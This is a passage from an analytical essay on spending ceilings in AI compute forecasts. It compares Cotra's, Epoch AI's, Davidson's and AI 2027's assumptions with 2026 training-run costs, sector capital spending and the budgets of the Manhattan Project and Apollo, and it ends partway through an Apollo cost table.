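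One percent of gross world product (GWP) is $1.26 trillion, or about 4 percent of US GDP. A modeller who replaces "US GDP" with "GWP" but keeps the ceiling at 1 percent therefore raises the dollar limit about fourfold. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, it takes about nineteen months longer to reach the higher limit.

Measuring output at purchasing power parity (PPP) makes the difference larger. Economists convert each country's output at the rate that would make a typical basket of goods cost the same everywhere, which raises the measured output of countries where rents and haircuts are cheap. By this measure, world output in 2026 is $219 trillion in the IMF's October edition, and 1 percent of US GDP is 0.15 percent of it. The method can also change which country's output is used, because the largest economy is the United States at market rates and China at PPP.

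Market exchange rates suit a ceiling on AI spending better than purchasing power parity (PPP) does, because Nvidia does not charge less for chips in countries where local services are cheap. There is some reason to use PPP when a state builds with its own labor and materials, but by Epoch AI's figures, everything other than computing hardware makes up only about a third of the cost of a typical data center. The case for PPP would be stronger for a state that produced its own advanced chips.

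A ceiling's dollar value also depends on the year and on whether the dollars are adjusted for inflation. One percent of US GDP has risen from $233 billion in 2021 to $318 billion, and much of that rise is inflation. In the IMF's April projections, world output in current dollars rises by 6.9 percent between 2025 and 2026, while real growth at market exchange rates is 2.6 percent. Exchange rates account for some of the gap. For example, the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* series converts each year's output at that year's official rates, so a weaker dollar raises measured world output even if production hasn't changed. A model like Cotra's, whose ceiling grows 3 percent a year, uses constant dollars, so the spending it compares with the ceiling must also be in constant dollars.

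### Comparing the sector's capex with a ceiling for one run

The most common mistake with these figures is to compare the whole AI sector's investment with a ceiling designed for a single run. The mistake is easy to make because the sector's capex in 2026 is about 3 percent of US GDP and almost 1 percent of GWP. A reader who remembers "one percent of GDP" from Cotra could conclude that AI spending has already exceeded her cap, or at least has little room left to grow.

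The most expensive known training run is far below the cap. If it cost $400 million, which is in the range Poleg's chart suggests, it came to about 0.001 percent of US GDP, and spending on the largest run could grow 800-fold before reaching the cap. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that would take between seven and eight years.

Sector-wide capex of 1 percent of US GDP implies a much smaller share for a single training run. If capex settled at that level, it would total $318 billion a year, with about $217 billion going to hardware. Once purchases only replace what wears out, that $217 billion is also the yearly amortized cost of all the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A developer with 12.5 percent of the hardware would have $27 billion of computing a year. If it devoted the same share of its computing to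 final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would together cost about $2 billion, or 0.006 percent of GDP. In an extreme case, where one developer controlled half the world's AI chips and used two-thirds of them on a single run for nine months, the run would cost $54 billion, or 0.17 percent of GDP.

The easiest way to spot the mistake in a forecast is to look at its starting value. A spending curve for the largest run should start in 2026 at between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars, so one that starts at hundreds of billions is measuring capex, even if it is labeled otherwise.

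Some forecasts give only FLOP, so readers need to check the price of computation. Multiplying a chip's lifetime computation per dollar of purchase price by the sector's capex gives the lifetime computation of every chip sold that year, which is more than any single run could use. To estimate the computation for one run, the modeller has to subtract the cost of buildings and power from capex, then multiply by the share of chips that one developer controls, the share of those that it uses for the run, and the fraction of their working life that the run lasts.

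If a forecast projects both the cost of the largest run and the sector's investment, the two projections can also be checked against each other. The hardware for a six-month run costs about ten times the run's amortized cost, or about five times its cost at cloud prices. If that hardware would cost more than the sector's projected capex over the preceding five years, the modeller has probably allocated the whole sector's budget to one run.

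## How later models set the ceiling or do without one

Two models from 2023 keep the basic structure of Cotra's forecast but measure the ceiling against world output. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model caps the cost of one training run at a share of gross world product. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* sets two limits, one on the world's total spending on computation and one on the share of the world's computation that a single run can use. AI 2027's Compute Forecast, from 2025, works from the expected supply of chips instead of a share of output.

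| Model | Year | What the limit applies to | Compared with | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | One run, at rental prices | GDP of the largest national economy | 1% | Spending grows with GDP, at 3% a year |
| Direct Approach | 2023 | One run | GWP | An estimate that users can change | Spending grows with GWP |
| Davidson | 2023 | All spending on computation in a year | GWP | 10% | Spending grows with GWP |
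| Davidson | 2023 | Computation in one run | What the world's chips could do in a year | About 10% | The run grows only as fast as the world's computing |
| Davidson | 2023 | One run, from his two limits combined | GWP | About 1% | Spending grows with GWP |
| AI 2027 | 2025 | The leading company's computing | Expected chip supply | About 20% goes to training runs | Training grows with the company's chips |

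Davidson's limit for a single run looks the same as Cotra's but is about four times higher, because he uses world output.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI estimated the computation needed for transformative AI without Cotra's comparisons to the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that Epoch AI started from a scaling law, a measured relationship between the computation used to train a language model and how well the model predicts text. It used this law to estimate how much of a model's scientific writing a reader would need to see to tell that a machine had written it. If the reader would need more than the length of a typical paper, Epoch AI assumed that the model could do a scientist's work. The computation needed to train such a model is an upper bound, since AI might transform the economy in some easier way.

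The budget for a run depends on what the largest run costs now, how quickly that cost grows, how quickly the world economy grows, and the maximum percentage of GWP that anyone would spend on one run. By default the model starts from a $60 million run in 2023. Epoch AI's default 80 percent confidence interval for spending growth is 34 to 91.4 percent a year. With these inputs, Hadshar got a median date of 2036 for transformative AI.

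The maximum share of GWP probably has little effect on that median. If the maximum is 1 percent, or $1.26 trillion at 2026 output, a $60 million run whose cost grows 91.4 percent a year would reach it in 2038. At 34 percent growth, the run would reach it in 2057. Costs would reach a 0.1 percent ceiling in about 2035 at the faster rate and 2049 at the slower one. Some simulations use faster growth and would reach the ceiling sooner, but in most simulations the ceiling affects only the later part of the forecast.

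The growth range has better support than the ceiling. Epoch AI based its default inputs on historical trends, and past training costs provide some evidence of how fast costs will rise over the next few years but very little of where the rise will stop, because no developer has yet spent close to 1 percent of GWP on a run. The maximum share is therefore a judgment, even in a model built mostly from measurements. Epoch AI also warned users not to read the model's output as its authors' overall view.

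So far, growth has stayed within the model's range. If the most expensive training run by mid-2026 cost about $400 million, the record cost has risen by 70 to 90 percent a year since the model's starting point.

Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the data behind the scaling law it had used. According to Convergence Analysis, correcting them brings the model's dates forward. The correction changes the estimate of how much computation a transformative system needs, but not the spending limit.

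### If spending slows long before the ceiling

The XPT superforecasters' low spending forecasts also delay the Direct Approach's date, though by less than they delay Cotra's. When Hadshar put their inputs into the model, with spending growing 6.4 to 11 percent a year, the median date moved from 2036 to 2065. Slower spending growth again contributed most to the delay, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress. Even at 11 percent a year, the largest run in 2100 would cost just under $100 billion, well short of 1 percent of US GDP.

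Some of the tournament teams thought developers would run out of useful ways to spend more money. DeepMind had recently found, with a model called Chinchilla, that language models needed more training text than developers had been giving them. If good text was scarce, larger models would be a waste of money until someone found more. Other participants expected cheaper chips, better methods and the reuse of trained models to offset the growing size of training runs, so that costs would level off after 2030 or even fall. One suggestion was that the recent increases came from researchers showing off, and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

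The argument from cheaper chips is weaker than it seems, because developers have mostly responded to cheaper computation by buying more of it rather than saving money. The cost of the most expensive training run kept rising after 2023 even though chips improved. But most of the forecasters' growth path lies after 2030, when a shortage of data or profit could still slow spending.

Slow spending was also not the main reason these forecasters doubted that transformative AI would come soon. With their inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53 percent chance of it by 2070. When the organizers asked the superforecasters directly, defining it by economic growth of more than 15 percent in a year, their median answer was 3.75 percent.

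### Why Davidson split the ceiling

Davidson modeled how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The length of time depends partly on how fast training runs grow during that period, and he expected investment to accelerate once governments, militaries and large companies "wake up" to what AI is worth. In his model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks.

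The case for such an acceleration is that investment was tiny compared with the possible gains. Davidson estimated that AI could add $10 trillion to $20 trillion a year to world output if it did 20 percent of cognitive work. He reached the higher figure by assuming that the workers AI replaced would move to the remaining 80 percent of tasks, which would then have a quarter more labor. At the time, the world was spending about $20 billion a year on AI chips.

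A developer that suddenly wants a much larger training run can get the chips in two ways. It can take over chips that already exist, or would have gone to someone else, or it can wait for manufacturers to make more. Davidson therefore wrote the cost of a run as a product:

dollars spent on the largest run = dollars spent on computation worldwide × share of the world's computation used in that run

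The share can rise quickly, because the developer needs only to outbid other users and connect the chips. Total spending rises more slowly, because it depends on building factories. Davidson estimated that after "wake up" the cost of the largest run would first grow about 2.6-fold a year, mostly because the share was rising. Once the share reached its limit, growth would fall to about 1.25-fold a year. A model with a single ceiling, like Cotra's, can't show this slowdown, which may come long before spending is a large percentage of GDP.

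The split also shows how one very large jump could happen. Davidson describes a company that contracts with Nvidia or TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, for most of a year's production and uses the chips to train a model with a hundred times the computation of any before it. If transformative AI needed only a hundred times more computation than existing systems, this could be enough. But the company couldn't repeat the jump the next year, because it would already be using most of the available chips.

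### Ten percent of world output

Davidson capped total spending on computation at 10 percent of GWP, which he put at about $10 trillion a year. About 60 percent of GDP goes to wages, so he reasoned that if AI took over the work of human brains, the world might spend a comparable share on renting the chips that AI runs on. He then lowered the share to 10 percent to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the possibility that AI labor would be cheaper than human labor, for example because machines and buildings had become the scarce inputs.

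This argument is about an economy in which AI has already replaced most human thinking, but the model applies the limit in the years before that. Davidson answers that weaker systems will by then be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year. That makes very large budgets possible, but it isn't a reason to choose 10 percent over 5 or 20, and he gives no calculation for the reduction from 60.

Davidson seems to have changed his mind about the size of the ceiling. The long version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the limit as 10 percent, but the next sentence is "Why 30%?" A footnote takes a tenth of 30 percent of GWP to get 3 percent for the largest training run, while the published summary gives 1 percent. His limit on spending for research into better chips is also 3 percent of GWP in the long version and 1 percent in the summary. A forecaster who takes a ceiling from Davidson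 should use the summary's figures. The leftover figures also show that the wage argument was compatible with a ceiling three times as high.

His estimate of how fast total spending could grow is somewhat better supported. He based it on TSMC's revenue, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Each comparison gave a rough range, and the average of the three midpoints was 22 percent a year, compounding continuously, which is the 1.25-fold growth above. He said he would be surprised by a rate below 10 percent or above 40. He recognized that munitions are an imperfect guide, because governments could convert existing factories to make shells but can't convert them to make advanced chips.

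AI chip sales have since grown faster than that. Epoch AI's dashboard figures for computing power sold and performance per dollar imply that spending on AI chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. Even Davidson's upper figure of 40 percent, compounded over a year, is only 1.5-fold. The figures are not entirely comparable, because he was estimating growth in the output of the whole chip industry, and AI chips can grow faster for a while by taking factory space from other products, as he noted in 2022. But if AI chips can still take more space from those products, a developer can expand faster and for longer than his 22 percent suggests.

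Davidson also ignored changes in chip prices by treating a dollar of spending as a fixed quantity of chips. If a rush of buyers doubled the price, the increase would not count as growth in spending in his model. This matters when comparing actual AI budgets with his 10 percent limit, because part of a real budget may pay for higher profit margins at the chip designer.

### A tenth of the world's chips

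The limit for a single training run is also about 10 percent of what the world's chips could compute in a year of continuous use. A developer could reach it by using 30 percent of the chips for four months. Davidson called this "somewhat aggressive" but thought developers would have strong economic reasons to combine their computing.

To work out how far the share could rise, Davidson needed an estimate of the world's computing capacity. Drew Lohn of CSET spent about ten hours on one and arrived at roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year for discrete graphics processors, the type of chip most useful for AI, or ten times as much if he included the ordinary processors in devices such as phones. Davidson thought either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The largest publicly known run in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run that used a tenth of the world's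 capacity would have been 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

He expected most of that room to disappear by 2030. Spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's computing would grow only about fivefold. That would leave room for a further increase of 10 to 100 times. The result depends heavily on whether training can use only specialized AI chips. There would be more room if developers could also use the chips in laptops and phones, or convert the factories that make them.

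Davidson's figures for how quickly the share rises are also inconsistent. He guessed that it could grow tenfold in about two years, or threefold a year, and the summary repeats the threefold figure. But the summary gives the growth rate as 72 percent, and the long version uses 75 percent in its totals. Since he defines his rates as continuous, both mean only about twofold growth a year, and a tenfold increase would take just over three years. Anyone who copies the figure into another model should check whether it means threefold or twofold growth.

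### How much the limits matter in Davidson's model

In most of Davidson's simulations, AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches either 10 percent of GWP in total or 1 percent for one run. His growth rates help explain why. At his rate of 22 percent a year, spending on computation would take about 13 years to reach $10 trillion if it started at $550 billion a year, roughly the semiconductor industry's revenue when he was writing, and 28 years if it started at $20 billion, the size of the market for AI chips. How fast spending grows after "wake up" and the limit on the share of chips therefore matter more in his model than the ceiling as a percentage of world output.

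His spending limits also rise faster than Cotra's when AI succeeds, because he let automation increase economic growth. If growth in GWP went from 3 to 7 percent, growth in spending on the largest run would also rise by four percentage points. His dates are earlier than Cotra's, and he attributed about two years of the difference to the faster rise in the share of output spent on a run and about six years to AI speeding up research and economic growth.

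Davidson called his numbers for rising investment "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and said that his model made "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes before and after the world recognizes AI's potential. The model's weakness is that spending rises after "wake up" because Davidson set it to rise, even if the next AI model would not earn back its cost. Epoch AI later built GATE, a model in which investment buys computation, computation automates work, and the extra output funds more investment.

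### Starting from the supply of chips

AI 2027's Compute Forecast and later models from the same group, the AI Futures Project, are based on expected hardware supply and investment. This makes sense for forecasts of only a few years, because chip factories and data centers take years to build and a forecaster can learn a good deal from projects already under way.

These forecasts still need an assumption about how much of the supply goes into training. AI 2027 assumes that a company uses 20 percent of its computing for training, so a company with OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing would use 2 to 3 percent of the world total. Davidson's maximum for a single run is at least three times that. Davidson was asking how far a developer could go if it put nearly everything into one model, while AI 2027's figure describes how a company might sensibly divide its chips between training, experiments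 and customers.

Spending can affect the date in such a model even without a ceiling. In the later AI Futures work, the forecasters estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to automate coding. They take the trend over time in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, convert it into a trend over effective compute, and extrapolate to the required task length. If investment slows, effective compute grows more slowly and the forecast date becomes later. They could replace the estimate based on task length with Cotra's biological one and keep the same projection of compute.

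Over longer periods, a forecast based on chip supply also has to account for limits on spending. If the AI sector's capex is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 1.7-fold a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for chips, it would pass 10 percent of 2026 world output in about five years. A forecaster who extends current supply trends into the 2030s is then assuming that the world will spend more on AI hardware than Davidson allowed for all computation, and needs to explain who would pay for it.

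## How close spending had come to the ceiling by late 2026

By late 2026 the most expensive known training run had cost about 0.001 percent of US GDP, while the AI sector was investing about 3 percent of US GDP a year. The sector's investment had passed 1 percent of GDP in 2025, but Cotra's 1 percent cap applies only to the cost of a single training run.

### The largest run

The best available estimates, Poleg's chart for July 2026 and the midpoint of the range for GPT-4.5, put the record at about $400 million.

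Developers' budgets give a better idea of how expensive an unpublished run could be. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026. If it divided that sum as it did in 2024, about 7 percent, or $3.5 billion, would go to final training runs for several models. An unpublished run could therefore have cost several times the known record. It could hardly have come near 1 percent of GDP, because a run that size would cost more than six times OpenAI's whole computing budget, which also covers serving customers and other research.

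What counts as a training run is also becoming less clear. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks. An estimate that covers only initial training may leave out a growing part of the cost.

The table compares these sums with US GDP of $31.8 trillion and GWP of $126.3 trillion, both for 2026. The $10 billion run is hypothetical.

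| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run, mid-2026 | $400 million | 0.0013% | 0.0003% |
| All of OpenAI's final runs in 2026, if it divides its computing as in 2024 | $3.5 billion | 0.011% | 0.003% |
| A $10 billion run | $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| OpenAI's whole computing budget, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| Cotra's cap on one run | $318 billion | 1% | 0.25% |
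| The whole sector's capex, 2026 | about $1 trillion | 3.1% | 0.8% |

Uncertainty about the cost of unpublished runs affects long-range forecasts less than its size suggests. If the most expensive run actually cost $3.5 billion, almost nine times the known record, spending that grows 2.4-fold a year would reach the ceiling only two and a half years sooner.

### What the sector invests

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia Business School, adds up the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which do much of the building. The total rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, or about 1.3 percent of US GDP. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be about 2.5 percent of GDP.

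These percentages compare worldwide spending with the output of the United States alone. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the big cloud companies' capex goes to the United States. On that assumption, the five companies' spending there comes to about $560 billion in 2026, or 1.8 percent of U.S. GDP. The true share for AI could be lower, because some of the capex has nothing to do with AI, or higher, because other firms also build data centers.

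Estimates that start from national statistics differ mainly in what they include. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used investment in all information-processing equipment and software, including office laptops and payroll software, which Fortune (2025) put at 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the blogger Paul Kedrosky counted only AI data centers and estimated that spending on them was nearing 2 percent. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that AI-related investment can also include the factories that make chips and the computers other businesses buy because of AI.

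Epoch AI tries to separate AI from ordinary business spending by adding up data center construction, networking equipment and the part of computer investment that exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. This keeps most office computers out of the total, but it assumes that investment in non-AI computers has stayed on that trend. If businesses have cut back on other computers to pay for AI, the method undercounts AI spending.

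Writers sometimes report a much larger percentage because they confuse a share of GDP growth with a share of GDP. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* attributes to Federal Reserve researchers an estimate that AI-related spending made up roughly 20 percent of US GDP over a year. That would be more than $6 trillion, six times what the whole sector invests worldwide. The 20 percent almost certainly refers to GDP growth. In Furman's figures, spending equal to 4 percent of GDP accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the same half-year.

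The worldwide share has been rising faster than forecasters expected. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey projected that companies would need to invest $6.7 trillion in data centers from 2025 to 2030. MUFG's *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) gives McKinsey's baseline for AI alone as just over $5 trillion. These totals average about 0.8 and 0.6 percent of GWP over the six years, assuming that world output grows 5 percent a year in current dollars. The AI sector's capex reached about 0.8 percent in 2026, only the second year of the period.

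### The projection for 2025 to 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. Those figures are from his September draft, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the page for a podcast about the paper, repeats them. Some sources give lower figures. $8.2 trillion and 2.8 percent come from his March 2026 draft, which the September draft replaced. Another pair, about $9 trillion and 3.2 percent, matches neither draft.

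The increase came from a change of method. A gigawatt of AI data center costs about $41 billion in both drafts, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. In March he multiplied this by 200 gigawatts of possible new capacity. In September he counted 183 gigawatts that developers would finish by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at the same price, and added the $2.8 trillion they would spend by then on another 118 gigawatts due later. This second part is more than a quarter of the total, and it depends on developers still starting new projects at the end of the period.

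The cost per gigawatt looks sound because it is close to the $44 billion that Epoch AI's figures imply. The amount of construction is much less certain. The country has about 57 gigawatts installed, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, so adding 183 gigawatts in seven years would mean building more than three times the existing capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the 183 gigawatts conservative, but he also warns of construction delays and uncertain demand.

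His average also implies that investment keeps rising well beyond its 2026 level. If the five companies' capex stands in for the first two years, about $1.2 trillion of the $10.3 trillion will have been spent by the end of 2026. The other six years would then have to average $1.5 trillion each. CBS News reports that Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects the big cloud companies to spend $1 trillion in 2027 and thinks a slowdown is likely after that. If their capex stayed at $1 trillion a year through 2032, the eight-year total would be $7.2 trillion, or about 2.5 percent of GDP a year. The comparison is rough, because the companies also build abroad and other firms build in the United States, but it suggests that a slowdown could remove a large part of the projected spending even if investment didn't collapse.

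Spending equal to 3.63 percent of US GDP is about 0.9 percent of gross world product, far below Davidson's limit of 10 percent for all spending on computation.

### How little of the investment reaches one run

Investment across the AI sector can pass 1 percent of GDP long before spending on a single training run does, because it buys equipment that many firms use for several years and for many purposes. If hardware purchases reach $680 billion in 2026 after growing 1.7-fold a year, and hardware lasts five years, the world's AI hardware has an amortized cost of about $300 billion that year. If a developer had an eighth of that hardware and split its computing budget as OpenAI did in 2024, it would spend $2.7 billion on final training runs, less than 0.01 percent of US GDP.

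The same reasoning applies to the buildout Van Nieuwerburgh projects. Suppose hardware investment settled at the level his 3.63 percent implies and purchases only replaced what wore out. A developer that had an eighth of the hardware and divided its use as OpenAI does would spend about 0.02 percent of GDP a year on its final training runs. If one developer controlled half the hardware and used two-thirds of it for a single nine-month run, that run's amortized cost would be about 0.6 percent of GDP, or perhaps 1.2 percent at cloud prices similar to Cotra's. The largest American investment boom projected in the sources discussed here would therefore make a run at Cotra's cap physically possible, but only if one developer took over most of the country's new computing for it.

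### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of what the largest training run would cost can be scored roughly against the known record. The cost estimate for GPT-4.5 ranges from $130 million to $1.2 billion, so only large forecasting errors can be identified with certainty.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted cost of the largest run | Best estimate of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, main forecast | 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | About $390 million |
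| Cotra, conservative forecast | 2020 | $300 million in 2025 | About $390 million |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | Passed by 2023 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | About $300 million by 2050 | Probably passed in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, adjusted forecast | 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | About $390 million |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | $1 billion by the start of 2027 | About $400 million by July 2026 |

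Cotra's $1 billion forecast was probably about three times too high. She used 2020 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the next five years, so GPT-4.5's $390 million cost is a little over $300 million in her terms, almost exactly her conservative forecast. However, the growth she expected after 2025 now looks slow. She expected spending to double about every two years, but record spending has recently doubled about every year. If that continues, it will overtake her path by about 2030.

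The $1 billion training run that Cottier and colleagues projected is still possible. The highest known cost of a run would have to grow 2.5-fold in half a year to reach that figure, but a developer may already have completed such a run without publishing its cost. Amodei's remark that someone would spend close to $1 billion on a run in 2024 is equally hard to check, since GPT-4.5 could have cost that much.

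The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did worse, since developers seem to have reached the spending level they had forecast for 2050 about 25 years early. The question also covered unreleased models, but Hadshar notes that the forecasters' explanations never mentioned that the most expensive run might be secret.

This error had a large effect on the dates that Cotra's model gave with the superforecasters' inputs. Cotra projected that spending would be close to the cap by 2050, at around $500 billion, more than a thousand times what the superforecasters expected. With their median inputs, the model gives about a 20 percent chance that the computation for transformative AI is affordable by 2050, compared with 46 percent with Cotra's own. Their most aggressive inputs raise the chance to 32 percent and give a median date of about 2065. With their most conservative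 inputs, the median date is after 2100.

Correcting the spending forecast would not bring the model all the way back to Cotra's date. The superforecasters also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, while she expected it to halve every 2.5. Part of that gap exists because the question covered retail chip prices and left out improvements specific to machine learning, which Cotra included. However, the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, with the computation needed for a fixed result in image recognition halving every 1.6 years. That forecast is weaker evidence about transformative AI because it concerns a narrow task on which progress is easier.

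The tournament's experts, few of whom specialized in AI, did better than the superforecasters on spending, with forecasts about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's inputs. When Hadshar ran the model with the experts' numbers, most still gave results similar to the superforecasters'. The exception was the experts' most aggressive inputs, which gave about a 51 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050.

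### When a run would cost $233 billion

In 2023 Epoch AI made two forecasts of when the largest training run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. The forecasts are eight years apart, and training costs so far fit both fairly well.

Epoch AI's simpler forecast assumed that training costs would keep growing 3.1-fold a year, as they had across 124 machine-learning systems released between 2009 and 2022. It started from the most expensive system in the data, Google's language model Minerva, at $3.27 million. The cost of a training run would then pass $233 billion in 2032, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2031 to 2036.

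Epoch AI's other forecast, its best guess, was that spending would reach the ceiling in 2040. Costs had grown only about 1.6-fold a year among systems that used unusually large amounts of computation, and Epoch AI expected growth to slow as budgets became harder to raise. It therefore assumed a $380 million training run in 2025 and growth of 1.6-fold a year after that. The interval, 2033 to 2062, is wide because the annual growth rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.3-fold and twofold. Epoch AI warned that the adjustments relied partly on intuition.

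By mid-2026 the simple trend implies a run of about $330 million and the best guess about $600 million. The known record lies between them. The simple trend's good result is partly luck. GPT-4, released in March 2023 at an estimated $40 million, cost about five times what the trend implies for that month, and slower growth since then has brought the record back towards the trend. The two cost estimates also use different accounting methods, and Epoch AI cautioned that any single estimate in its data could be several times too high or too low, though it had more confidence in the growth rates.

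Training spending has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4, which is at the very top of the best-guess forecast's range and well below the simple trend. This suggests that spending will reach the ceiling between 2032 and 2040 if growth continues. The two forecasts will be easier to tell apart by early 2030, when the simple trend puts the cost of a training run at about $15 billion and the best guess puts it at about $3 billion.

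Epoch AI's regression on large systems alone has already underestimated costs. It predicted that a typical large-scale system would cost $80 million at the beginning of 2030. The most expensive run should cost more than a typical one, but GPT-4.5 probably cost nearly five times that amount five years earlier. The regression used only 25 systems, and some very expensive early ones, such as AlphaGo Zero, made later growth look slow.

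### What would count against a ceiling

A spending ceiling fails outright when somebody completes a run that costs more than it allows. How soon that could happen depends on how high the ceiling is. The table starts from a $400 million run in mid-2026, holds US GDP at its 2026 level, and assumes that the cost of a run grows at either the twofold rate in Poleg's chart or the 3.5-fold rate in Epoch AI's dashboard.

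| Ceiling on one run | Dollar value | Reached at twofold growth | Reached at 3.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of US GDP | $3.2 billion | Mid-2029 | Early 2028 |
| 0.1% | $32 billion | Late 2032 | Around the start of 2030 |
| 1% | $318 billion | Early 2036 | Late 2031 |

If an unpublished run has already cost $3.5 billion, the lowest of these ceilings is already wrong. Training costs alone can't disprove a ceiling of 1 percent before the 2030s, so until then anyone defending that figure needs other evidence.

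Hardware orders can be an earlier sign that a ceiling is too low. A six-month run needs hardware worth about ten times the run's amortized cost, so a run with an amortized cost of 0.1 percent of GDP needs about $318 billion of hardware. If one developer ordered that much for a single training system, a forecaster with a ceiling of 0.1 percent would have reason to raise it a year or more before the run began. An order of the same size for serving customers would be much weaker evidence, although the developer might later train on some of those chips.

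It is harder to show that a ceiling is too high. A pause in cost growth is not enough evidence, since the tournament's forecasters relied on one and spending then rose far past their forecasts. Costs may also stop growing because developers lack good training data or get better results by spending on post-training.

A forecaster should lower the ceiling after a pause only if the cause is financial, meaning that developers can't raise the money for larger runs or decide the improvement isn't worth the price, even though chips and power are available and larger runs still produce better models. The lower ceiling would apply only to private firms, since a government might fund a run that investors had refused.

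## Using the Manhattan Project and Apollo as yardsticks

Most of the evidence that a government might pay for a training run that investors had refused to fund comes from two American programs, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Forecasters usually quote higher percentages than these programs' budgets support. Each program cost between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of US GDP in its peak year. The Manhattan Project's total cost was about 1 percent of one year's GDP, and Apollo's was a little over 3 percent.

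### The Manhattan Project's budget

The usual source for a comparison is a US Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). It puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion over five fiscal years. In its peak year, the project accounted for 0.4 percent of GDP and 1.0 percent of total federal spending.

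A note to Stine's figures dates the Manhattan Project's peak spending to 1946, which can't be right. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, according to Energy Department data in Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023). That leaves about $300 million for 1946, or 0.13 percent of GDP. Both sources put the peak in 1944, and Stine's percentages fit that year well. If peak spending was 1.0 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP, then outlays were about 40 percent of GDP. They were slightly higher than that in 1944 and only about a quarter of GDP in fiscal 1946. So the date is probably a slip, and the percentages are sound and imply spending of roughly $0.9 billion in the peak year.

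The Manhattan Project's total cost of $2.2 billion was 0.96 percent of US GDP in 1945. Cotra's figure of 1.7 percent equals the same sum divided by GDP in 1941, before the war had raised the dollar value of American output by three-quarters. Hutcheson (2010), in *The Chip Insider*, a semiconductor newsletter, treated the whole cost as 1940 spending and scaled it to $281 billion in the 2010 economy, more than twice what 1945 GDP would give.

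On the 1945 figure, a training run at Cotra's cap of 1 percent of GDP would cost slightly more than the entire Manhattan Project.

### Apollo's budget

Published totals for Apollo's cost range from $19.4 billion to $28 billion. NASA told Congress in 1973 that the program had cost $25.4 billion. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, later rebuilt the yearly figures from NASA's budget submissions and got $25.8 billion. Of this, $20.6 billion went directly to spacecraft, rockets and operations, and $5.2 billion paid for buildings, salaries and the tracking network. Adding Project Gemini and the robotic missions that prepared for Apollo brings the total to $28 billion.

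Stine used the lowest figure, $19.4 billion, from an older NASA table. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, advises against using that table at all. The table omits all indirect costs and lists no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961.

The yearly spending below comes from Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so GDP for each is the average of the two calendar years it spans. The last column applies each share to 2026 US GDP of $31.8 trillion.

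| Fiscal year | Apollo spending | GDP | Share of GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $0.88 billion | $583 billion | 0.15% | $48 billion |
| 1963 | $2.00 billion | $621 billion | 0.32% | $102 billion |
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | $661 billion | 0.48% | $153 billion |
| 1965 | $3.20 billion | $713 billion | 0.45% | $143 billion |
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | $778 billion | 0.43% | $136 billion |
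| 1967 | $3.38 billion | $837 billion | 0.40% | $128 billion |
| 1968 | $3.01 billion | $900 billion | 0.33% | $106 billion |
| 1969 | $2.45 billion | $979 billion | 0.25% | $80 billion |
| 1970 | $1.93 billion | $1,045 billion | 0.19% | $59 billion |
| 1971 | $1.11 billion | $1,119 billion | 0.10% | $32 billion |

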